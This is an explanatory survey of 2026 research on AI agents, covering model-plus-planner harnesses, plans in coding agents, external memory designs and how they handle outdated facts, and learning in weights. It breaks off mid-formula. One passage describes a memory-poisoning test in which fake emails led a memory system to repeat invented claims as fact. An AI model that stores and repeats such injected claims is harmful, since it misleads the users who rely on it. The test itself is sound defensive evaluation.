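With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the sets and 90% in the fourth.

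### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Google's two models suggest that newer models gain less from an added search procedure or planner, since the gain fell from 15 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 gained more than the smaller, older GPT-5-mini, but only because GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided.

That result is strange, and GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or no reasoning, which can make a large difference. On *DeepPlanning*, a test of realistic travel and shopping plans (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 completed 44.6% of tasks with high reasoning and 4.5% with none. If GPT-5.4 was similarly limited, the planner mostly replaced reasoning that the model could have done itself.

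With the planner, all four models reached about 90% or more, so the gain depended mainly on how badly each did without it. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve, so the test can't show whether a planner would help it with larger problems. Combining a model with a planner could still be useful there, because GPT-5 and the planner LAMA did well on different types of competition problem. A harness could try both and use a validator to pick a plan that works.

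The planner also seems to help only when the model is at least moderately capable. On sandwich-making problems, it raised GPT-5-mini from 0% to 34% but left the older GPT-4o at 0%. But on floor-painting problems, it raised GPT-4o from 0% to 43.7%. A planner helps most when a model can describe a problem correctly but can't solve it.

A language model can find it harder to describe a problem to a planner than to solve it directly. La Malfa and colleagues tested the longest of Monti and colleagues' Sokoban corridors, which have 90 to 100 squares. Adding a planner raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. A conventional planner should solve such a corridor easily, so the models' descriptions were probably wrong. To describe a corridor, the model has to count the squares and specify which are next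 to each other.

Planners helped less on Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of calendar, meeting and trip planning. Its tasks require finding times and routes that satisfy several constraints, rather than planning long sequences of actions. GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing.

Some of these scores are also misleading. GPT-5.4 got only 5.3% of the trips right without the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash got 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues found that the official answers to the trip problems count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 may do the same. A planner can't correct this, because it uses whichever interpretation the model put into the description.

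La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched the official answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the scores without the planner varied by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by 12 on one task. The large PlanBench gains are much bigger than this variation, but differences of a few points mean little.

Most combinations of language models and planners have been tried only on small, classical problems, according to *TESS* (2026). Experts have traditionally written the descriptions that planners work from. This is still practical where the rules rarely change, as in a warehouse, because the language model then only has to supply the current situation and the goal.

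### Training a model to go back

Training can teach a model to abandon a bad branch on its own. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models on correct solutions. The models then tried to continue from various points in a solution while a program checked their steps. The researchers turned failed branches into training examples in which the correct response is a command to return to an earlier step, along with the reason.

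When a trained model gives this command, the harness removes the failed steps from the context. It can leave a short note about them so that the model doesn't repeat the mistake.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on failed branches too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding a path through a hidden network | 0% | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11% | 65% | 82% |
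| 4×4 sudoku, hardest level | 0% | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 0% | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The gain was largest in the hidden network, where the model is shown only the exits from its current position and often has to go back from a dead end. In Blocksworld, the gain was 21 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 13. Going back helped with only about 11% of the nearly 700 Blocksworld problems that the model could solve only with this training, so most of the improvement there probably came from the additional practice.

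More training on failures didn't always help. Tripling it for sudoku made the models better at choosing where to return, but they usually solved fewer puzzles. All of these tasks had a program that could check every step exactly, which made it possible to label the failures.

### Plans that coding agents write and revise

Coding agents often write a plan in ordinary language and update it as they work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that starts a separate instance of the model for planning. This instance can read files but not change them. It writes a plan to a file, and the main instance shows the plan to the user. Once the user approves it, the main instance carries out the steps and tracks its progress. In an earlier version, the main instance itself switched into a read-only planning mode and sometimes got stuck there until someone intervened.

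Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested such a plan by switching it on and off while keeping the rest of the harness the same. With the plan on, the harness prompted the model for a list of steps at the start, let the model update the list, and showed it the current version at every turn. They ran the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

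| Model | Solved without a plan | Solved with a plan | Cost per task without a plan | Cost per task with a plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's success rate changed statistically significantly. It stopped before editing any code in 68.6% of runs without a plan, compared with 27.8% of runs with one. The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping it working. For the two strongest models, the plan reduced costs by about 30%, largely because they spent less time rechecking their changes. The study included no leading commercial models, so it doesn't show whether a plan would help them.

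Developers can also write the plan themselves. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by four models in a harness whose standard plan has four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. All four models solved fewer problems without this plan, and more when the harness repeated it every five steps.

Leaving one stage out of a plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted the final check. But some of the harm had little to do with planning. When the plan had no stage for reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and the harness couldn't run them.

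Following a good plan can also make a model fail. Each model solved a few problems only when it had no plan. With the plan, it wrote a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing the code to pass that test. Liu and colleagues point out that the models could also have solved these problems from memory, since they may have seen the solutions in training.

These experiments used benchmarks with known solutions. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says it is still unknown whether plan files improve work in real software projects. It suggests comparing how quickly developers accept changes, and how often they later undo them, with and without a plan file.

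### Plans that no program can fully check

Realistic planning is difficult even when every requirement is clear, because one mistake can spoil the whole plan. In *DeepPlanning*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, a model has to search thousands of records on transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then write a minute-by-minute itinerary within a budget. In other tasks, it has to choose the best combination of products and coupons for a shopping cart. Software checks the results.

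GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did best. It met all of the traveller's personal requirements in 83.3% of the travel tasks and scored 88.5% on general feasibility, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were entirely correct. Feasibility alone involves 21 checks, and if a model passed each one 95% of the time, independently, it would pass all of them only 34% of the time.

According to Zhang and colleagues, models left out necessary searches, missed unstated constraints such as sold-out flights, and failed to check that the whole plan was consistent. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The checking software could serve as a verifier in a loop like LLM-Modulo, but the researchers were able to write it because they built each task around known constraints. A real traveller would have to specify those constraints first.

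For many important plans, nobody can write such a checker. *Planning is unsolved*, by the AI research software company Elicit, gives the example of a Phase II trial, which tests whether a drug works in patients. It argues that language models still give little help with such plans because they don't seem to develop a coherent picture of the situation. It also distinguishes between a model that plans its own task well and one that helps people make better plans. Elicit offers no measurements and is developing planning tools for drug companies, so its judgment is weak evidence of how well models plan.

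Its explanation of why such planning is hard to improve is more convincing. A programmer can run a test within seconds, but feedback on most plans comes slowly. A drug company may wait years for the results of a trial and never find out how a different design would have turned out. A good plan can also fail through bad luck, so one result is weak evidence of a plan's quality. Elicit therefore wants to check how a model arrived at a plan, including whether it considered all the relevant evidence.

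Checking plans still requires a judge. *GRASP* (2026) uses a language model to score each candidate plan from 0 to 100 and chooses the plan with the highest score. A language model can give a high score to a plan with a hidden conflict, although the paper calls this step a "strict constraint-satisfaction and feasibility check". Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans may even favour those whose faults the model fails to detect.

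Elicit is also testing a tool in which a language model uses data to generate many ways a trial could unfold, with different enrolment rates, dropout rates and competitors' results. Another model then looks for weaknesses in the plan. This resembles the simulation phase of a tree search and could reveal problems that a single forecast would miss. But if the simulated trials underestimate how many patients drop out, the tool will favour plans that work only in the simulation.

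## How do systems keep memories outside the model, and how well does it work?

A job that lasts for weeks can produce more text than a model can use well, and each new conversation starts with an empty context window. A harness can store information outside the model and return some of it to the context when needed. In 2023, Newman doubted that saved notes would be enough, partly because outdated notes accumulate alongside their corrections. Researchers have since tested this problem directly.

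### What a longer context window solves

The leading models of 2026 can take in about a million tokens, so the simplest form of memory is to save the whole history and include it in every prompt. This works well while the history is short.

Developers often test long contexts by hiding a piece of text, called a "needle", and asking the model to find it. In a harder version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to repeat the reply to a specific one, such as the fifth. A high score shows that the model can find a passage when told which one to look for. Using a long history is harder. To work out a team's current budget, for example, a model may have to collect every statement about it, put them in order and identify which ones later decisions replaced.

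*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this with facts about 20 simulated users, asking about the same facts at eight points as each history grew. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which could read the entire history so far, correctly answered 68.8% of questions about the current state of a fact at the first two points and 32.7% at the last two. On questions about how a fact had changed over time, its score fell from 49.0% to 6.7%. This part of the study used small or inexpensive models, so the leading models' scores may fall less.

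### Shortening the history

Truncation removes the oldest text when the context is full, regardless of its importance. It takes almost no computation. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared it with other methods on questions about synthetic chats and emails. A model that saw the full history answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, and one that saw only the most recent events, about 1,800 tokens, answered 73.0% correctly.

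In compaction, a model summarises the history, and the harness replaces it with the summary. If the model writes only that "the budget was approved and later revised", the amounts are lost, and a later summary can't restore them unless the harness has also saved the original text.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, measured this loss by changing what a memory system called LightMem stored. When it stored the users' original messages, LightMem gave exactly the expected answer to 24.2% of questions on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations. Removing only filler words lowered this to 23.6%, but storing summaries lowered it to 8.5%.

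Compaction can also remove a warning that the model still needs. *AMBER* (2026) used web tasks to examine MemAgent, which repeatedly rewrites a short memory. When the model tried an impossible action, the website's error message went into its memory. That information remained in 25.6% of runs two steps later and in 0.8% five steps later. MemAgent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for a system that added new notes without rewriting the old ones.

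Many harnesses discard the model's chain of thought after each turn because it is long. The context then shows what the model did but not why, so when debugging, the model may test an explanation it has already ruled out. Retained reasoning avoids this by keeping the earlier chain of thought available, but it uses more of the context window and keeps the model's mistakes along with its useful conclusions. Those mistakes could mislead the model later, since Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the context can lead to new ones.

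### The four parts of an external memory

Zhou, Li and colleagues divide external memory into representation, extraction, retrieval and maintenance. Suppose that Julie, a finance director, approves a $40,000 project budget in March. In May she moves to another department and Omar replaces her. In June he raises the budget to $55,000.

Extraction turns the conversation into entries, such as "Julie approved a $40,000 budget". If the model leaves out that she approved it as finance director, no later part of the system can recover it. More detailed extraction can help or hurt. On the LoCoMo benchmark, a memory system called MemOS gave exact answers to 25.5% of questions with its fast method and 2.5% with its more detailed one. On LongMemEval, which asks about facts spread over many chats, the detailed method did slightly better.

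Representation is the form in which the system stores these entries. A text file can hold them as sentences. A graph can store Julie, Omar and the budget as points, with labelled links such as "approved" between them and the dates when each link was true. The system can then easily look up everything connected to the budget.

Retrieval selects entries for the context window. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which characters controlled by language models live in a small town, ranks each entry by a weighted sum:

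score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency falls with time, a language model rates importance, and relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the question. Suppose someone asks how much Julie's project can spend, and all three scores have a weight of 1.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March: Julie approved a $40,000 budget | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
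| June: Omar raised the budget to $55,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The outdated entry scores higher because it mentions Julie and the new one doesn't. Giving recency more weight would fix this case, but it would also rank a recent remark about lunch above an old but valid contract. The formula has no way to represent that the June entry replaces the March one.

Maintenance is how the system handles such changes. It can overwrite the old amount, keep both entries, or keep the old one but mark it as no longer valid. Overwriting gives the right answer about the current budget but erases the record of what Julie approved. Marking the old entry keeps both amounts available, as long as the search takes the marks into account.

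Julie's move in May is harder to handle. The entry about it doesn't mention the budget, but the move changes who can approve the next increase. *MEME* tested six memory systems on changes with indirect consequences like this. On average, they answered 2.9% of the questions about these consequences correctly. They recognised only 1.4% of the cases in which a change had made an earlier answer uncertain. Most stronger language models didn't help much, except for Claude Opus 4.7 in an agent that kept its notes in files.

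### Finding the current version of a fact

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates the simpler problem of a fact with several versions. A memory store might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry that he plays for TotalEnergies. Both match a question about his current team equally well. Murshed built a test from 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020 and reported results on 468 of them. When the system stored everything and searched by similarity, an outdated version came first 53% of the time.

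Moving the more recent of the top two results to first place put a current fact at the top for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. However, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 55.8% to 32.9% when Qwen2.5-14B read the results, and rose only from 61.1% to 67.7% with GLM-4.6. Both models still saw the old and new versions together, without dates. When Murshed added the year to each entry, both models answered 94 to 96% correctly, whichever version came first.

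Deleting the outdated version also works, but the system has to recognise that two entries are about the same fact. Exact name matching put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every entry used the full name. When later entries used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 16.9%. A method that compared three-letter groups within the names reached 71.4%.

Murshed also tested three memory systems that developers already use, on 150 of the facts. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly using what each system returned.

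| System | Full names (% correct) | Short names (% correct) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Store everything, search by similarity | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Mem0, older release | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Mem0, newer release | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| LangMem | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| Perfect overwriting | 100 | 95.3 |

Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. Mem0's newer release dropped the step that decides whether a new fact updates an old one. LangMem's result depended on which model managed its entries. When GLM-4.6 managed them, the entries included chronologies that mixed old and current values, and accuracy with full names fell to 61.3%.

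These tests are small and use only one answering model, but they suggest that for facts this simple, dates matter more than an elaborate design. When the memory kept everything and showed the year, the same model scored 95.9% on the larger set, higher than with any of the three products. This approach needs reliable dates, and Mem0 doesn't return dates that show when a fact was valid.

### When is memory worse than no memory?

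In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task. Memory helped at first, but a hidden change reversed which tools worked. After the change, an agent that kept all its old memory entries succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory.

Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help in this simulation, because the system saved only successful choices. An agent that followed outdated advice kept failing, so it had no new success to save.

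The researchers' own method, also called TEPA, counts how often later experience supports or contradicts an entry. With s supporting and f contradicting observations, it estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA stops using the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also drops an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%. With three outcomes in the recent record, two contradictions are enough. Under these rules, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time after the change.

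A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in this experiment. It shows how outdated memory can do harm but not how often it would mislead a real model. The paper expresses the condition for harm as

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the chance that the search returns an outdated entry, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If the search returns outdated entries 80% of the time and the agent follows them half the time, memory does harm unless the correct entries raise the agent's success rate by at least 40 percentage points. Showing the agent each entry's date can reduce η even if the search doesn't improve.

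*When Memory Lies* (2026) found the same kind of harm in a test with a real model. GPT-4o had to cross a game map with deadly holes. It succeeded in 14.4% of runs when it relied on an outdated map, compared with 28.8% when it had no memory. Checking each memory entry before use removed most of the harm.

Memory can also remain useful after a change. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), memory raised the share of business tasks that agents completed from 39% to between 61% and 73%. In another test, the structure of the underlying data changed partway through, and agents with memory still earned average rewards of 0.500 and 0.565, compared with 0.215 for those without it. The higher score came from a system that checked the data itself and updated its notes before the next task. Presumably many of the old lessons still applied, whereas the *TEPA* simulation had reversed the choices recorded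 in memory.

A memory system should overwrite some facts and keep a permanent record of others. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends overwriting facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. The error messages in *AMBER* were different because a later observation didn't make them false. A system could overwrite the current budget but keep a dated log of who approved each amount.

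### What the standard tests miss

LoCoMo tests whether a system can recall events, work out when they happened and combine facts from a long conversation. LongMemEval spreads facts over many chats and includes questions about facts that have changed. Both usually produce an average score, which can hide important differences.

Spencer cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers. The audit also found that a language model judging answers accepted almost 63% of deliberately wrong ones. A difference of a few points on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

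Zhou, Li and colleagues compared 12 memory systems on these and other tests and found no overall winner. Zep, which uses the same design as Graphiti, did best on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, with 44.4%. A model given the whole history got 20.0% and Mem0 got 15.6%. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests there were only 45 questions. If so, Zep led Cognee, the next best system, by three questions.

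The more elaborate systems were also slow. Zep took 155 seconds per question on average, including the time to build its memory, while LightMem took 3.7 seconds. MemoryOS nearly matched Zep's overall quality in 29 seconds. Systems that reorganised a large part of the memory after each new entry were generally the slowest.

Long and colleagues show that a single score can hide how a system's accuracy changes over a history. The table gives the accuracy of four of their 13 systems at the first two and last two points in each history.

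| System | Current state, early | Current state, late | How it changed, early | How it changed, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash reading everything | 66.0% | 39.7% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| HippoRAG, a graph search | 69.7% | 45.4% | 33.0% | 13.4% |
| Mem-T, a trained memory manager | 58.9% | 40.4% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.1% | 31.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |

HippoRAG was best at finding the current state late in the history, while Mem-T was best at explaining how that state had changed. A system can, for instance, identify Omar as the finance director without being able to identify Julie as his predecessor.

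The researchers also asked about things the user had never mentioned, and asked some questions that contained false assumptions. Mem0 correctly declined to answer 99.3% of the first kind. But it corrected only 14.6% of the false assumptions, usually declining to answer those questions too. So a system can appear cautious because it rarely uses its memory.

Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using the evidence, not retrieving it. They checked whether a simple search could find the chat containing the evidence for each of 300 questions. It failed for only 21. For 220 others it found the chat, but the system being tested had still answered incorrectly. When they gave the answering model only the relevant evidence, it got more than 80% of such questions right.

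Finding the right chat is much less precise than finding the right sentence. The experiment shows that the information was available and that models could use it once someone had picked it out. Better selection might therefore solve much of what the paper calls a problem of use. Most of the systems used GPT-4o mini to write the answers, and a stronger model might need less help.

A system can answer most questions correctly even when its memory is missing much of what it should contain. In *DyadMem* (2026), the best complete system answered 74.9% of questions correctly, although it had stored only 18.6% of the information it should have. When given the correct memories, it answered 95.0% correctly. A user who asks about one of the missing facts would run into a weakness that the overall score doesn't show.

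### Does the best design change with use?

Spencer compared several memory designs on nine weeks of synthetic chats and emails. The curated summary has a fixed maximum size, so new information eventually pushes out old. The graph keeps everything, and the layered system combines a graph with a summary. Each score in the table comes from 108 questions about six fictional users, asked three times.

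| What the model could read | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curated summary | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Entries found by similarity | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Entries from a graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The summary beat the graph at week 3 but was 12 percentage points behind by week 9. On questions about the earliest events, the summary's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph reached 100%. A short trial could therefore lead a company to choose a system that later loses the earliest information its users gave it.

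The comparison with the full history is less certain. A second language model, used as a stricter judge, marked 272 answers correct for the full history at week 9 and 260 for the layered system. The full history was also no more than about 5,200 tokens long, and a modern context window can hold nearly 200 times that. The results show what happens when a small memory fills up, but not which design works best with millions of tokens. Spencer also developed the layered system and has released it as a software library, although the six users in the table were created after its design was fixed.

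Longer and more complicated histories can produce much lower scores. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, the company's report on its own test, gives the best systems scores in the low 20s out of 100 over a three-month period. The company also spot-checked newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The gap between Genies' scores and Spencer's shows how much results depend on the questions and the scoring.

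Errors often start when the system writes an entry. In Spencer's tests over shorter periods, systems missed 24.2% of questions about facts they had stored badly or not at all, and 1.6% of questions about facts they had stored correctly. One system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, so when the user caught a cold, the rule for updating entries worked as intended and replaced the allergy.

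### False entries and memory in products

A false statement saved in persistent memory can affect answers for months, while one made in a normal conversation can disappear when the conversation ends. Spencer sent six fake messages, including a false invoice and an invented subscription, to systems that read email. A system that stored plain statements later repeated three of the six claims as fact, while a graph that stored each one as a claim by its sender repeated none as fact. Adding the word "unconfirmed" to a plain statement didn't reliably prevent the error. However, the test used fixed messages, and an attacker could adapt to the graph's defences.

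An entry can also become false after someone has checked it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models six stored memories with links to their sources, but let them check only a limited number. One memory contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn, and the models often relied on this memory without checking its source. Better rules for choosing which memories to check restored accurate decisions, so systems need a good way to decide when to consult a source as well as a link to it.

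Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read and change files that the harness keeps between conversations. In 2025, the company reported that this tool, combined with automatic removal of old tool results from the context, improved performance on an internal search test by 39%. Removing old results alone improved performance by 29%, so most of the gain came from clearing the context. Outside researchers can't verify either figure without access to the test.

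Google's Gemini keeps a summary of what it has learned about a user. The user can edit the summary, but can correct a false entry only if they notice it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it. If Julie deletes an incorrect budget from her notes, for example, the amount may remain in a summary that the system wrote earlier. The paper's review of 435 works on persistent memory and related topics found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

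## Can a model store what it learns in its own weights?

A model must reread a saved note each time it needs the information. Training changes the weights, so whatever a model learns that way is available in every forward pass without searching or using the context window.

Weights could also store skills that are hard to write down. A longtime magazine editor can tell when a sentence doesn't suit the magazine, but may be unable to give a rule that would let a newcomer do the same. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who soon forgets the exact words of a first lecture on machine learning but may keep the intuition for years.

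A model can also store a fact in its weights without being able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked, for instance, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained repeatedly on the same sentence often recited the fact without answering the question. Counting such recitations as correct raised these models' scores by 26 to 28 percentage points, but raised the scores of models trained on 24 varied examples of each fact by only 3 to 4 points.

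### Why new learning damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, both equal to 1. It answers question A with their sum and question B with the first weight alone. The correct answers are 2 and 3, so the network already gets A right. Training only on B raises the first weight to 3, which changes the answer to A from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training would have to include both questions to reach them.

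In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 quiz facts, one at a time, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Training all the weights lowered its NaturalQuestions score by 89%, so a score of 20 would fall to about 2.

Mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, reduces forgetting. But the more a model has learned, the more old examples it has to train on again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change only part of the network.

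| Design | What changes | When | Main cost | Kept after the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural memory (Titans) | A small network inside the model | While the model reads | Extra computation for each token | Normally cleared |
| Test-time training (TTT-E2E) | Some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers | After about every 1,000 tokens | Slow initial training | No, each text starts from the same weights |
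| Memory layer | A few hundred or thousand entries out of a million | When new facts or documents arrive | The model needs a memory layer | Yes |
| Adapter | Small matrices added to existing layers | In a separate training run | A training run for each fact, document or user | Yes, if saved or merged |

### A memory that changes as the model reads

Titans is a design from Google Research that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, tested in models with 170 million to 760 million weights. Attention handles the recent text, and a small network M stores information from earlier text. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The memory should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is the squared distance between what it returns and the value:

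ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss shows how to change the memory to reduce the error. Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise", because it is large when the memory's output is far from the value. The memory then changes as follows:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here xₜ is the current token, and θ sets how strongly the memory responds to it. The momentum term, ηₜSₜ₋₁, carries over part of the previous change, so a surprising passage continues to affect the memory for a while. The forgetting term α removes a fraction of what the memory holds. The model computes θ, η and α from each token, so it can, for example, forget more when the subject changes.

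Suppose the memory M is a single number m that is multiplied by the key. At the start, m is 0, the key is 1 and the value is 10. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the gradient is −20 and m rises to 2. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −16. The change is 1.6 plus half of the previous change of 2, or 2.6, and m becomes 0.9 × 2 + 2.6 = 4.4. To read from the memory, the model computes a query from the current text and passes it through M without changing M.

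With 760 million weights, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight language tests, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary transformer and 51.4% for the best rival hybrid. Removing the forgetting term from the memory module lowered accuracy on a long-text test from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%. One version of Titans found 95 to 98% of the needles hidden in texts of 16,000 tokens, but the comparison left out a transformer with full attention, which has direct access to every earlier token and usually does very well on simple needle tests.

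Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) got less favourable results in an independent test, *Titans Revisited*, for which they had to rebuild the design because no public code was available. The memory helped slightly, since removing it lowered their model's accuracy at filling in hidden words from 5.5% to 5.2%. But when they froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory, 50 passes through the data changed the results only in the fourth decimal place. Their texts had at most 512 tokens, so this was a weak test of a design meant for very long texts.

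Titans adapts to a text but doesn't normally keep what it has learned. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) followed it with *ATLAS*, which updates the memory from a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one. They say that learning in such systems typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared, and they prefer to call the process "test time memorization" because the model's core weights stay the same.

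### Training on the current text

A model can also continue its ordinary training on the text it is reading. In TTT-E2E, the method that Tandon and colleagues developed, the model predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the actual text and updates some of its weights after every b tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the latest b tokens, and η sets the size of the step. With b at about 1,000, a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens or so, so the updated weights have to carry anything useful from further back. The updates change only the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

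Updating an ordinary model this way helped only slightly in a small trial, so the researchers trained the model to be updated this way. During training, the model updates its weights on a text as it will in use, and the training program adjusts the starting weights to reduce the prediction error after these updates. This requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would affect every later update, which makes training take 3.4 times as long as it does for a standard transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

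A 3-billion-weight version predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. However, some of its advantage in prediction was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so that part cannot come from learning while reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the nearby text, since later updates will adapt them to the rest.

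TTT-E2E was poor at exact recall. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. Compressing a text into weights can preserve its general patterns but lose a name or number, so a user would still need notes for those.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both Titans and TTT-E2E as long-term memory, which here means that information can influence the model over a long text, but not necessarily in the next session. A developer could save the changed weights, but the paper lists drift and instability among the main risks of this kind of update, and those risks would probably grow if the changes accumulated over many sessions.

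Training at the time of use can also improve a skill. Tandon and colleagues describe how AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a language model to generate easier versions of each problem. It then trained on these with reinforcement learning before attempting the original. This is much closer to learning than to taking notes, but each problem requires its own round of training.

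### Changing a few entries in a large memory

A memory layer replaces one of a model's feed-forward layers with a large table of keys and values. Lin and colleagues tested a model whose table had a million entries. For each token, the layer does four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 entries whose keys best match the token's internal state and combines their values. The keys and values are weights, so training can permanently change one entry without changing the others.

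Updating every entry that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some entries serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σc(j)] × ln[(B + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the new material uses entry i, and Σc(j) is the total for all entries. B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 here), and n(i) is the number of those batches that use entry i. Suppose two entries each account for 2% of the uses in the new material. If the first is used in 4 of the 1,000 ordinary batches and the second in 900, the first scores about 50 times as high. Training then changes only the highest-scoring entries, 500 of them in the experiment with quiz facts.

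| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score after learning the facts |
|---|---:|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| Training an adapter | 71% |
| Updating selected memory entries | 11% |

The model with the memory layer learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. It also forgot less when trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Part of its advantage came from a different training algorithm, but it still forgot less than the others when all three used the same algorithm.

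Lin's team built the memory layer into the model from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that were already trained. It also reported little forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged performance on mathematics problems. But a model with a large lookup table can't necessarily keep learning. Zhoubian and colleagues describe Engram, another lookup memory, as fixed after training.

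### Small adapters

An adapter adds a small correction to an existing weight matrix. In LoRA, the most common type, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + BA

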